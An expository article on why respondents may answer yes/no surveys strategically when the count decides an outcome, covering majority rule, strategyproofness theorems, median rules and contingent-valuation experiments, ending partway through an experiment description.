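# Strategic answers to yes/no questions when the survey decides what is done

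## How a survey answer becomes a vote, and why that can distort it

Most surveys collect opinions and leave someone else to decide what to do about them. In a few, the count of answers determines what is done, and respondents know this beforehand. Each answer then works as a vote, and economists and political theorists study such surveys with the tools they developed for studying elections.

Suppose an employer asks 101 staff, "Is the old building unsafe?", and announces that a majority of yes answers will close it and move everyone to a new site. One employee has worked in the old building for years and thinks it is safe. But the new site is ten minutes from the employee's home, and the old one is an hour away. Saying yes carries no penalty and might shorten the commute. So the employee says yes, and the employer counts a report of danger that the employee doesn't believe.

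The employer's tally counts every yes the same way, whatever the reason for it. A yes could express a preference between closing the building and keeping it open, or an opinion about the condition of the beams. It could also be an attempt to influence the count, made by someone who would answer differently if the result didn't affect what was done.

Mixing votes based on self-interest with votes based on the common good can produce odd results even when nobody lies. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells an example by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in which option A is in the interest of 40% of voters and option B is in the interest of the other 60%. Only 20% of voters, spread evenly across both groups, believe that A serves the common good. If the A group votes for its own interest and the B group votes for what its members think serves the common good, A gets all of the 40% plus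 a fifth of the 60%, and wins with 52%. The majority has then chosen an option that benefits a minority and that 80% of voters think is worse for the community. The numbers are contrived, but it is common for voters to answer different questions in the same vote.

Rousseau made a similar complaint in the *Social Contract*, where he wrote that a citizen who sells a vote is "answering a different question from the one he was asked". Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) quote the line in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, in a debate over whether votes are preferences or judgments. It matters there because adding up many people's judgments can make a group wiser than its members, but only if the judgments are about the same thing.

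### What makes an answer truthful

Respondents answer "Do you want the building closed?" truthfully by reporting their preference, and "Is the building unsafe?" by reporting their belief about a fact. The commuter wants the building closed but believes it is safe, so yes is an honest answer to the first question and a lie in answer to the second. Rewording the question changes which answer is honest but not the effect of any answer, because under the employer's announcement 51 yes answers close the building either way.

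*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) points out that a person can believe something without wanting the group to declare it. It gives the example of an oil company owner who accepts that CO2 emissions warm the planet but will pay higher taxes if the group says so.

The motive for a false answer can be unselfish. In another of their examples, a university committee of three grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research, and decides each question by majority vote. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, one only at teaching, and one only at research. If all three vote honestly, the candidate passes both votes two to one and gets tenure, although two members think it undeserved. The member who thinks only the research is good can prevent this by voting that it is bad. That member would be answering a factual question falsely,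 perhaps only so that the right people get tenure.

The *decision rule* is the procedure that turns the answers into one of two actions; the employer uses majority rule. A respondent's *stake* is what they gain or lose from the action itself, apart from any payment for answering. A *private signal* is the respondent's own evidence about which answer is correct, such as a crack in a stairwell, and their *opinion* is the answer the signal favours. A *strategic answer* is one chosen for its effect on the decision, whether or not it is true. A respondent is *pivotal* when their answer alone changes the action taken.

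A decision rule is *strategyproof* if a truthful answer is never worse for the respondent, whatever the others do. Whether majority rule passes depends on what "truthful" means. For a preference between two actions it does pass, for reasons that the next section works through. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, also credits it with making honesty the best strategy on factual questions, but on the assumption that respondents want the decision to match their own opinion. The commuter wants the opposite. If the other 100 staff split evenly, a truthful no keeps the building open and a false yes closes it. One such case is enough to break the guarantee. (Even a respondent who wants only the correct decision may have reason to depart from a private signal, because being pivotal is itself a clue about what the others have seen. That is a separate problem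 and comes later.)

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each respondent, from which nobody can gain by changing alone. If all 101 staff say yes, no single switch can keep the building open, so a unanimous yes is an equilibrium even if they all think the building is sound and want to stay. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group can gain by changing together either. The unanimous yes is not a strong equilibrium, because 51 people could switch together and keep the building open.

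### How much a strategic answer is worth

The commuter gains from lying only if the lie changes whether the building closes. So the expected gain from lying is the value to the commuter of changing that outcome, multiplied by the chance that the lie changes it.

Under majority rule with 101 respondents, the commuter is pivotal exactly when the other 100 split 50 to 50. If each of them independently says yes with probability p, the chance of that is

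C(100, 50) × p⁵⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰,

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to pick 50 people out of 100. With p at 0.5 the chance is about 0.08. For this coin-flip case Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, give the approximation √(2/πn) for n voters, which also comes to 0.08 here. With p at 0.6 the chance drops to about 0.01, and with p at 0.7 to roughly 1 in 77,000. Put a value of $1,000 on ending the commute, and the false yes is worth about $80 in an evenly divided office, $10 in one that leans 60–40, and a cent or so in one that leans 70–30.

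The commuter doesn't know p. Someone who treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely should put the chance at exactly 1 in 101, again about 0.01. That is probably a better figure than 0.08, because real votes are rarely as close as coin flips. With a million voters, the coin-flip model implies a typical margin of about a tenth of a percentage point, and Gelman and colleagues observe that the margin in large elections is usually much wider. They count about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century, with no ties. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2001) found that one vote in 100,000 in congressional elections, and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by one vote.

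The number of respondents also matters more than the coin-flip formula implies. In that formula, the chance of being pivotal shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested this on American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* and rejected it. The chance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so ten times as many respondents means about a tenth of the incentive, rather than almost a third.

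This encourages honesty, up to a point. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014) note in *Voting and Causal Responsibility* that an exceedingly small chance of making a difference gives a correspondingly small incentive. The discomfort of lying doesn't shrink with that chance, because the respondent lies for certain but benefits only in the rare event of a tie. A commuter who would give up $20 to avoid lying lies in the evenly divided office, where the lie is worth $80, but tells the truth in the 60–40 office, where it is worth $10.

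Unfortunately, the same small chance of being pivotal also reduces the reward for getting the answer right. Reading the engineer's report takes an hour whatever the others do, and the hour is useful only if the report changes the reader's mind and the reader's answer then decides the result. A big survey therefore weakens both the motive to distort and the motive to take care. Answers may then reflect neither self-interest nor evidence. On the "expressive" account of voting, which Brennan and Sayre-McCord mention, people whose votes hardly matter use them to express an attitude, and a staff survey covers many things people have attitudes about.

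In small groups with money at stake, people do distort their answers. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, ran a field experiment with 1,345 owners of tiny businesses in Amravati, India. They put neighbours into groups of about five and asked them to rank one another on business profits, household income and assets, among other things. They told a random half that the reports were only for research, and the other half that the reports would help decide who received $100 grants. When grants were at stake, the correlation between the reports and the true outcomes was 30% to 34% lower, and respondents tilted their reports towards themselves, their families and their close friends. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, later reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error. The experiment is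 strong evidence that the motive is real, but it gives little idea of how much distortion to expect in a large poll, because respondents ranked people instead of voting yes or no, and one report among five weighs far more than one among 101.

### When honest answers lean one way

A majority can also be wrong when everyone answers honestly and has nothing to gain. Suppose old buildings look alarming, so that 90% of staff would honestly call the building unsafe if it were unsafe, and 75% would if it were sound. The majority then says "unsafe" in both cases. Riley, who gives these percentages, calls this *statistical bias*, a tendency of honest opinions to lean one way whatever the truth is. He distinguishes it from the bias of people who shade their answers because they care about the result.

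Strategic answers and honest mistakes call for different remedies. Hiding the consequences of the survey, or paying people for accuracy, might get the commuter to answer honestly, but neither would help with staff who already say what they think. Riley concedes that the two problems are hard to tell apart in practice, because a crowd that leans towards yes looks the same whether its members are mistaken or answering strategically. Randomly assigning who faces the stakes, as Hussam and colleagues did, gets around this. An honest lean should appear in both halves of the sample, so the gap between them measures the effect of the stakes.

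The following numerical example illustrates statistical bias, and later sections use it to compare methods. A panel votes on whether a proposal is good and accepts it if a majority answers yes. Proposals are equally likely to be good or bad. A good proposal impresses 40% of panellists and a bad one impresses 10%, and panellists form their impressions independently given the proposal's quality. The percentages are again Riley's, who applied them to the judges of a debate between Harvard students and a team of prison inmates.

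Each impression is real evidence. By Bayes' rule, a panellist who is impressed should put the chance that the proposal is good at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. One who is not impressed should put it at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. So impressed panellists honestly answer yes and the rest honestly answer no. Assume that nobody has a stake and everybody answers honestly:

| Panel size | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals rejected | Correct decisions overall |
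|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 3 | 35% | 97% | 66% |
| 11 | 25% | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 101 | 2% | practically 100% | 51% |

Beyond the smallest panels, adding panellists makes decisions worse. In a large panel, the share of yes answers settles close to 40% for a good proposal and close to 10% for a bad one. Both are below half, so if panellists answer honestly, majority rule rejects every proposal and is right only about the half that are bad.

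This is consistent with Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that its members judge independently and are each right more often than not. The panellists are each right 65% of the time, but their errors are not independent, because they are all looking at the same proposal and a good proposal misleads most of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the version of the theorem that allows for a shared cause of this kind. It has a stricter condition, that each member must be right more often than wrong in every state of the world, which here means about good proposals as well as bad ones. The panellists don't meet this condition, because they are right 90% of the time on bad proposals but only 40% of the time on good ones.

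The number of yes answers still distinguishes good proposals from bad ones. With 101 panellists, a good proposal gets about 40 yes answers and a bad one about 10, so an organiser who accepted any proposal with more than 25 would almost never be wrong. But to choose that cut-off, the organiser has to know in advance that good proposals impress 40% of panellists and bad ones 10%. With a more generous panel, where good proposals impress 90% and bad ones 60%, an organiser using the same cut-off would accept everything.

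## Why a yes/no vote between two outcomes leaves no reason to hide a preference

Suppose the employer with 101 staff changes the question to "Do you want the old building closed?" and keeps the rule that 51 yes answers close it. No employee can now get a better result by answering untruthfully, whatever they expect their colleagues to do.

The proof takes a few lines and needs two assumptions. There are only two outcomes, and an extra yes never hurts the yes side, so changing a no to a yes can't turn a closure into a reprieve. Take an employee who wants the building closed, and fix everyone else's answers in any way at all. The employee's own answer can then relate to the outcome in four ways:

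- The building closes whether the employee says yes or no.
- The building stays open whether the employee says yes or no.
- A yes closes the building and a no keeps it open.
- A yes keeps the building open and a no closes it.

In the first two cases, the answer makes no difference. In the third, yes is better. The fourth can't happen, because it would require an extra yes to hurt the yes side. So yes is never worse, and the same argument with yes and no swapped covers an employee who wants to stay. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the stake or the chance of being pivotal.

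The assumption about extra yes answers is also necessary. If a rule ever lets an extra yes flip the result to no, a yes supporter in that situation does better by saying no. Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020) state in *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference* that when nobody is indifferent between two outcomes, the strategyproof rules are exactly those under which added support for an outcome never hurts it. In a finite group, coalitions can't manipulate these rules either, because the members can all gain only if they all want the same outcome, and in that case they are all answering for it already.

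Many rules besides majority rule pass this test. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) proves this for supermajority thresholds, including versions in which neither side wins without enough votes. In the panel example, the organiser could accept any proposal with more than 25 yes answers out of 101, and that rule would also pass. People who simply want the proposal accepted or rejected still have no reason to hide their preference when the cut-off moves away from half.

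### Gibbard's theorem and May's theorem

Adding a third possible outcome can give voters a reason to hide their preferences. Suppose the employer adds the option of repairing the building while staff stay in it, and picks whichever option gets the most votes, with ties going to closure. Forty-two staff want to close the building, 42 want to leave it as it is, and 17 want repairs. If they all vote honestly, the tie closes the building. A repair supporter who would rather leave the building as it is than close it can switch to "leave it as it is" and prevent the closure by 43 votes to 42.

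Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite, independently, proved that any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance either rewards a false ballot in some situation, guarantees one person their favourite outcome, or allows no more than two outcomes. A yes/no vote can avoid rewarding false answers because it falls under the last case. But this requires that there really are only two outcomes, so respondents who suspect the survey could lead to others may have a reason to answer falsely.

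Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether a lottery would help. One scheme he considers collects everyone's rankings, picks two options at random and lets the majority decide between them. A false ranking can change the result only if it misstates the voter's preference between those two options, and then the voter gets the one they like less. He showed that every strategyproof scheme for ranked ballots is a lottery over rules that either fix two possible outcomes in advance or let only one voter affect the result. He thought such a lottery was a grossly defective way to make community decisions.

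Strategyproofness alone does not determine which two-outcome rule to use. May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) shows that only majority rule meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. The rule must handle every combination of votes. It must treat voters alike (anonymity). It must also treat the two outcomes alike (neutrality), so that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. A shift of votes towards one outcome must never move the result away from it, and must break a tie in its favour (positive responsiveness).

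A rule that requires a two-thirds vote to close the building fails neutrality, and a rule that gives engineers extra votes fails anonymity, but both are strategyproof. The case for majority rule over them therefore rests on equal treatment, and there are sometimes good reasons for unequal treatment, such as the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

### Exaggeration on a scale

A rating scale seems more informative than a yes or no. Suppose five respondents honestly rate a project from 0 to 10, and the organiser funds it if the mean is at least 5. Three mildly favour the project and give it 6, and the other two dislike it and give it 1.

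| What respondents do | Scores | Mean | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 | 4.0 | No |
| One supporter exaggerates | 10, 6, 6, 1, 1 | 4.8 | No |
| Two supporters exaggerate | 10, 10, 6, 1, 1 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Both opponents exaggerate too | 10, 10, 6, 0, 0 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Everyone goes to the extremes | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 6.0 | Yes |

A higher score never hurts the project, so someone who wants it funded never does worse by giving a 10 instead of a 6. Once everyone exaggerates, with supporters giving a 10 and opponents a 0, the mean reaches 5 exactly when at least three of the five give a 10, which is a majority vote. Until then, respondents who exaggerate have more influence than honest ones, because an exaggerated 10 is five points above the threshold of 5 and an honest 6 is only one point above it.

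Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, give a similar example with two election candidates. A citizen who thinks both are good might honestly grade them 8 and 7, but has an incentive to grade them 10 and 1. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, however the scale is designed, any strategyproof rule that reliably produces a clear winner in a large electorate must ignore strength of preference and use only each voter's ranking of the candidates.

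Averaging causes the same problem when the average is the decision, such as how much to spend. Respondents who want more than the average report the maximum, and those who want less report the minimum. If they all have different ideal amounts, at most one reports anything in between in equilibrium.

### The median as a remedy

One way to keep a scale is to use the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order. Someone whose ideal amount is below the median can't change it by reporting an even lower amount, and reporting one above the median can only push the result further from what they want. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, illustrate this with Francis Galton's example of an ox. About 800 visitors to an agricultural fair guessed its weight, and the median guess was 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. None of them could have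 moved the median towards their own estimate by submitting a false one.

In the funding example, the median of the honest scores is 6, so an organiser who compares the median with 5 funds the project. Supporters who raise their scores to 10 and opponents who lower theirs to 0 don't change that decision. But the median is at least 5 exactly when at least three of the five people give 5 or more, so this is a majority vote again. It ignores how strongly the two opponents dislike the project, which was enough to block funding under the mean of the honest scores.

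The median's protection against strategic answers also depends on people having single-peaked preferences, meaning that each respondent has one ideal value and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) restates Moulin's 1980 theorem for this case. Among rules that use only people's ideal values and can produce any outcome, the strategyproof ones are exactly the median and its generalisations, such as "take the tenth-lowest answer".

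*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes that, without single-peaked preferences, the median is among the most manipulable rules of its class when measured by how many kinds of preference would ever make a lie beneficial. But to be sure that a lie won't backfire, a respondent needs to know more about the other reports than under other rules in the class. With 101 respondents, they need to know at least 51 of the other reports.

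People don't always answer honestly, even when they would lose nothing by doing so. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), 120 participants in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three public projects. Each participant had an assigned ideal split and earned more the closer the group's decision came to it. Half the groups used the mean proposal for each project, and the other half used the median, scaled so that the three amounts added to 100.

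Under the mean, participants largely proposed extreme values when they could easily see which extreme would help them. None of the 288 group decisions under the mean matched what honest proposals would have produced, compared with 39 of 288 under the median. Honest proposals were more common under the median, but many participants who couldn't improve the result still made false ones. Because of the scaling, a participant in one set-up who wanted a 20–20–60 split could get exactly that by proposing 35–35–30 if the others were honest, but nobody managed to do so.

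There is some reason for caution about the yes/no result. The proof shows only that an honest answer is never worse for the respondent than a false one, and respondents whose answers are unlikely to change the outcome lose almost nothing by answering falsely.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes/no vote keeps answers honest by leaving out information, including how strongly people feel. If a project would give three people $100 each and cost two others $1,000 each, a majority approves it even though the group loses $1,700 overall. According to a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ideal correction is to weight each person's vote in proportion to their stake. But the organiser would have to know the stakes, and asking for them brings back the incentive to exaggerate.

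A yes/no vote also doesn't record how confident each voter is. In the panel example, impressed panellists put the chance that the proposal is good at 80%, while unimpressed ones put it at 40%. The impressed panellists are therefore much surer of their yes than the unimpressed ones are of their no, but majority rule gives their answers equal weight.

Suppose the organiser asks for these probabilities instead, and everyone reports honestly. In a large panel, a good proposal gets an average of about 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%. A bad one gets about 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%. An organiser who accepts proposals with an average above 50% would almost always be right, whereas majority rule rejects every proposal. With 101 panellists, this is the same as accepting any proposal that impresses more than 25 of them, but the organiser no longer needs to know how generous the panel is. (The panellists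 do need to know, or they couldn't work out their probabilities.)

A probability is a rating on a scale from 0 to 100. If impressed panellists want the proposal accepted and unimpressed ones want it rejected, they have reason to report 100% and 0% respectively. If they do, the average is the share of panellists who were impressed, and a 50% threshold is the same as majority rule.

### Quorums, linked questions and margins

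Some surveys that look like simple yes/no votes don't meet the assumptions of the proof. Suppose the employer closes the building if yes answers outnumber no answers, but only if at least 51 of the 101 staff respond. So far 30 have said yes and 20 have said no. One more employee, who wants to stay, is deciding whether to respond. Answering no would make the vote valid and close the building by 30 to 21, while not responding would keep it open.

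Sometimes an opponent does better by voting no than by staying silent, though. If the others had split 31 to 30, the vote would already be valid, and one more no would tie it and save the building. So the best choice depends on what the others do, which shouldn't happen under a strategyproof rule. The four-case argument still holds for the choice between yes and no, but a turnout quorum adds the choice of not answering, which can be better than an honest no. The employer could fix this by requiring a minimum number of yes answers instead of a minimum number of responses, so that a no could never help the yes side.

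Linked questions cause a different problem, because several yes/no questions together have more than two outcomes. Suppose the employer asks "Should we close the old building?" and "Should we lease the new site?" and decides each by majority vote. One employee wants to move but would rather stay than have no office. That employee should say yes to closing the building if the lease will pass and no if it won't. The four-case argument applies to each question separately only for people whose preference on one doesn't depend on the result of the other.

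Logical links between factual questions are harder still. Dietrich and List describe three experts who are asked whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and whether it will in fact be ice-free. The first expert answers yes to all three, the second answers yes, no, no, and the third answers no, yes, no. Each expert is consistent, but the majority answers (yes, yes, no) contradict each other.

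The group could avoid the contradiction by working out the third answer from the first two, which would commit it to an ice-free ocean. But the second expert, who doesn't believe that conclusion, could then block it by falsely answering no to the first question. The committee members voting on tenure were in the same position. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions constrain one another, no rule can at once accept every consistent set of answers, always give a consistent result, treat respondents alike, treat competing sets of answers alike, and leave nobody an opportunity to manipulate.

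The proof also assumes that respondents care only about which action the employer takes. Suppose an employee wants the vote to close a building to pass, but only narrowly, because a large majority might encourage management to close other buildings too. There are now 102 results to care about, one for each possible number of yes answers. The share of yes answers is an average of ones and zeros, so this employee faces much the same choice as someone reporting to an averaging rule, and should say no if yes seems likely to win by too much. Keeping the count secret would remove this motive if staff believed it would stay secret.

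### Preferences and facts

The four-case argument also applies to the employer's original question, "Is the old building unsafe?" Saying yes is never worse for the commuter than saying no, because the argument doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the beams.

Riley points out that the debate between the Harvard students and the prison inmates was meant to find out which team was more skilled. If every judge had voted for the team they wanted to win, the verdict would have been an accurate count of their preferences.

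## Public-spending surveys and the conditions for truthful yes/no answers

Governments often need to know how much people value things they could never buy for themselves, such as a cleaner lake or the survival of a rare bird. One way to find out is a *contingent valuation* survey, which describes a project, states what it would cost the respondent's household, and asks whether the respondent would support it at that price. Different households see different prices, and analysts use the share of yes answers at each price to estimate how much people are willing to pay. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) notes that government cost-benefit analyses rely on these estimates and that courts admit them as evidence in environmental damage cases, such as those over oil spills.

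Here the analyst wants to learn people's preferences, and a yes/no vote between two outcomes gives nobody a reason to hide theirs. But unlike the employer, agencies that send out surveys rarely announce a decision rule. Respondents have to guess whether anyone will act on the answers, whether they will have to pay, and what will happen if most people say no.

In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) restate and extend an argument they first published in 2007. People who care about a decision, and who think a survey might affect it, will use their answers to influence it. The analyst should therefore work out which answer serves a respondent best and then check whether it is the true one, rather than start by assuming that respondents are honest.

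Carson and Groves call a survey *consequential* if respondents believe that their answers may influence a decision they care about. If a survey is inconsequential, no answer affects the respondent, so economic theory can't be used to predict what people will say.

### Four conditions for an honest answer

Suppose a town council asks residents, "Would you support a new footbridge if it added $100 to your household's tax bill this year?" One resident thinks the bridge is worth $60 to their household, and another thinks it is worth $150. Their truthful answers are no and yes. These are also their best answers if four things hold:

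- More yes answers make the council more likely to build the bridge, and the residents care whether it does.
- If the council builds the bridge, every household has to pay.
- The only possible outcomes are this bridge and no bridge.
- Residents believe that the bridge will cost them $100 and will be as described.

Let d be the amount by which one yes raises the chance that the council builds the bridge. Compared with a no, a yes changes a resident's expected benefit by

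d × (value of the bridge − $100).

For the first resident this is a loss of $40 × d, and for the second a gain of $50 × d. As long as d is above zero, its size doesn't affect which answer is better, so the council doesn't need to announce a threshold or bind itself to the result. It can also survey a random sample instead of the whole town.

In a large city, though, d is tiny and a false yes costs almost nothing. A survey there could meet all four conditions and still collect false yes answers from people who like supporting footbridges. How often this happens is an empirical question.

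### What goes wrong when a condition fails

If residents think the council will ignore the survey, the theory can't predict how they will answer. In most experiments, people whose answers have no effect say yes more often than people whose answers count. Economists call the gap *hypothetical bias*, and many treat it as a general defect of surveys. Carson and Groves reply that such experiments are "completely useless" for learning about surveys that respondents think will matter. This is a bit strong, since some respondents to any survey will think it won't matter, but the two situations are certainly different.

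Now suppose the council can't raise taxes and will instead appeal for donations of $100 if the survey shows enough support. The resident who values the bridge at $60 should say yes, because that makes the appeal more likely, and the resident can then give nothing and use a bridge that others paid for. The survey overstates what the bridge is worth to this resident, while the donations understate it. An analyst who treated the donations as the true value would conclude that the survey was wrong by at least $100, although the resident may have overstated by only $40. Carson and Groves question measuring a survey's bias this way.

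Surveys about new consumer products have a similar problem. If a company asks whether people would buy a folding bicycle for $400, anyone who thinks they might conceivably want one should say yes, because enough interest could get the bicycle into the shops and saying yes doesn't commit them to buying it. Unlike in the donation case, people can't get the bicycle without paying, so actual sales don't suffer from free riding.

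These two cases help explain why surveys tend to predict more donations and more sales of new products than actually follow, while polls taken shortly before referendums are usually quite accurate. Carson and Groves point out that this pattern would not arise if everyone answered honestly or if everyone exaggerated.

An option that the survey doesn't mention can push answers toward either yes or no. Suppose the resident who values the bridge at $150 suspects that, if the current plan is rejected, the council will propose an equally good bridge for $60. The current plan would gain the resident $50, and the cheaper one would gain them $90. If they think rejection has more than about a 56% chance of producing the cheaper plan, they should say no even though they want the bridge. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, give the example of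 school funding votes, where a defeated district may return with a smaller request. They also cite a survey about the Desert Protection Act in which people expected a different version of the bill if the current one failed.

A hidden option can also produce too many yes answers. If strong support for the footbridge would encourage the council to apply for an outside grant for a cycle path, a resident who wants the path may say yes to a bridge that isn't worth $100 to them.

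The last condition fails when residents don't believe the description. If the resident with the $150 valuation expects the bridge to run over budget and cost $180, they should say no. If the resident with the $60 valuation expects the national government to cover half the cost, they should say yes. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2012) describes these as truthful answers about a different proposal. The analyst can't work out what the residents think of the original proposal without knowing what they believed.

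Residents may also expect to pay and get nothing. Sun and Vásquez argue in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* that people who doubt delivery will rationally state lower values. In the simplest case, where respondents care only about expected value, the stated figure is the value of the finished project multiplied by the perceived chance of getting it. A resident who values the bridge at $150 but gives the council a 60% chance of finishing it should treat it as worth $90, and reject it at $100. Analysts often classify people who cite such distrust as protesters and drop them from the data. This removes a disproportionate number of no answers, including some that were sensible.

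### Votes on a baseball ticket

The most direct way to test the theory is to give people known preferences and see how they vote. Poe and Vossler pool four laboratory studies that did this. Each participant learned how much money they would receive and how much they would have to pay if the group voted yes. Of the 603 votes, 556 (92%) matched the participant's financial interest. Most exceptions involved small sums. However, students in Northern Ireland often voted against their interest even with $2 at stake, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

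These participants knew that their votes would count. Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, reported an experiment on what happens when votes might not count, and the 2004 draft by Carson and colleagues describes it in detail. The researchers recruited about 400 people at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona, and paid each of them $10 for turning up. Participants then voted on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive baseball games played. If more than half voted yes, everyone had to pay and got a stub; otherwise nobody did. This made an ordinary collectible something like a public good, with compulsory payment and no other way to get it.

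In some groups, the researchers rolled a die after a successful vote to decide whether it would take effect. In one group, the vote was purely hypothetical. Two more groups had a third possible outcome. If the vote passed but the die roll kept it from taking effect, everyone got the stub for free.

| Chance that a successful vote led to payment | If not, what happened? | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
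| 100% | – | 96 | 46% |
| 80% | Nothing | 46 | 41% |
| 50% | Nothing | 52 | 48% |
| 20% | Nothing | 50 | 44% |
| 0% (hypothetical) | Nothing | 58 | 60% |
| 80% | Free stub | 55 | 58% |
| 20% | Free stub | 49 | 71% |

The first four rows fit the theory, since the share of yes votes doesn't rise or fall with the chance that the vote counts. Together these groups voted 45% in favour, against 60% in the hypothetical group, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But most groups had only about 50 people, so each group's percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

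Landry and List ran a similar experiment with football ticket stubs, and Poe and Vossler report the results. At a price of $5, 33% voted yes when the vote was binding, 32% when it had a 50% chance of being binding, and 84% when it was hypothetical. At $10 the figures were 19%, 20% and 75%. In both experiments, people voted about the same way when the vote only had a chance of being binding as when it was certain to be. The gap between hypothetical and real votes differed greatly between the two experiments, which is at least consistent with the claim that theory can't predict hypothetical answers.

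The incentive that kept people honest in these votes must have been tiny. Suppose the 50 people in the 20% group all voted together. Each had about a 7% chance of casting the deciding vote, and the result had a 20% chance of taking effect. Someone who valued the stub at $5, and would lose $5 if the group bought it, therefore had an expected loss of about seven cents from falsely voting yes. If people were weighing seven cents against the pleasure of being agreeable, the 20% group should have voted much more like the hypothetical group. It seems more likely that people take a question more seriously once real money might change hands, and don't calculate much beyond that. This would be good news for surveys, because the incentives in a large survey are even smaller.

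The free stubs in the last two rows show what a third outcome can do. With a 20% chance of having to pay $10, the expected cost of a successful vote is $2, so anyone who values the stub at more than $2 should vote yes. With an 80% chance, the cut-off is $8. Without the free option it stays at $10, whatever the die does, because then people get a stub only if they pay for it. The yes votes should therefore be most common in the 20% group with free stubs and next most common in the 80% group with free stubs, which is what happened. (The difference between those two groups is less certain than the difference between either of them and the groups without free stubs.)

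An earlier experiment by Cummings and Taylor had found that yes votes did depend on the chance that the vote would count. Participants in Atlanta voted on paying for information booklets about an environmental hazard for poor people in New Mexico. Carson and colleagues suspect that these participants thought someone else might pay for the booklets if they didn't, and note that the results look like those of their own free-stub groups. This explanation is plausible but was made after the fact. It also suggests that the two-outcome condition is hard to meet, since even researchers trying to run a clean vote may have failed to meet it. The Tucson researchers announced the third outcome, but respondents in a real survey can imagine one without telling anybody.

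### From dice to advice

Real surveys usually say only that officials will see the results. Poe and Vossler describe an experiment by Vossler and Evans that came closer to those conditions. Students voted on whether everyone in their session should pay for a recycling container in a campus classroom. In one version, the majority decided. In another, the experimenters said they would treat the votes as advice, and that more yes votes would make the container more likely. A third version was hypothetical. The students' willingness to pay was about the same in the binding and advisory versions, and roughly twice as high in the hypothetical one.

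The village of North Scituate, Rhode Island, surveyed residents about a public water supply to help decide whether to hold an official vote. At a cost of $250 per household per quarter, 48.4% of respondents were in favour. The village then held a binding referendum at that price, and 45.7% voted yes, a difference well within sampling error. This is encouraging, but it is only one village voting at one price on a very concrete, local project. The residents also had good reason to think that the survey would affect what the village did next.

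### Asking about twelve projects instead of one

A single yes or no gives the analyst very little information. A yes at $100 shows only that the bridge is worth at least $100 to the resident. Researchers therefore like to ask each respondent about a series of projects with different features and prices, a method called a *discrete choice experiment*. This gives them much more data per person, but it can remove the incentive to answer honestly.

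Suppose the council asks separate yes/no questions about a steel bridge for $100 and a wooden one for $50, and will build whichever gets more support. A resident thinks both are worth the money but much prefers steel. Saying yes to the wooden bridge might help it beat the steel one, so the resident says no. The analyst then wrongly concludes that the wooden bridge isn't worth $50 to the resident.

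Vossler and colleagues prove that a series of yes/no questions still rewards honesty if three more conditions hold: the agency can carry out at most one project, each answer affects the chances of only the project it is about, and each project in the survey corresponds exactly to something the agency might do. The first condition avoids the employer's problem with linked questions about closing one building and leasing another.

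They then tested how much these conditions matter in practice, with 220 people in Quebec City. Each participant voted on 12 possible rows of trees on farmland, which differed in length, width and location, at prices from C$10 to C$75. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions:

- In the first, a 12-sided die picked one project, and a second roll decided whether to plant it, with a probability equal to its share of yes votes.
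- In the second, every vote became a poker chip in a bag, coloured for a yes to a particular project and black for a no. One draw decided the outcome.
- In the third, participants knew that their votes would decide whether a project went ahead, but learned the rule only afterwards.
- In the fourth, nobody paid and nobody planted anything as a direct result of the votes. As in the other three versions, participants knew that the results would go to policymakers.

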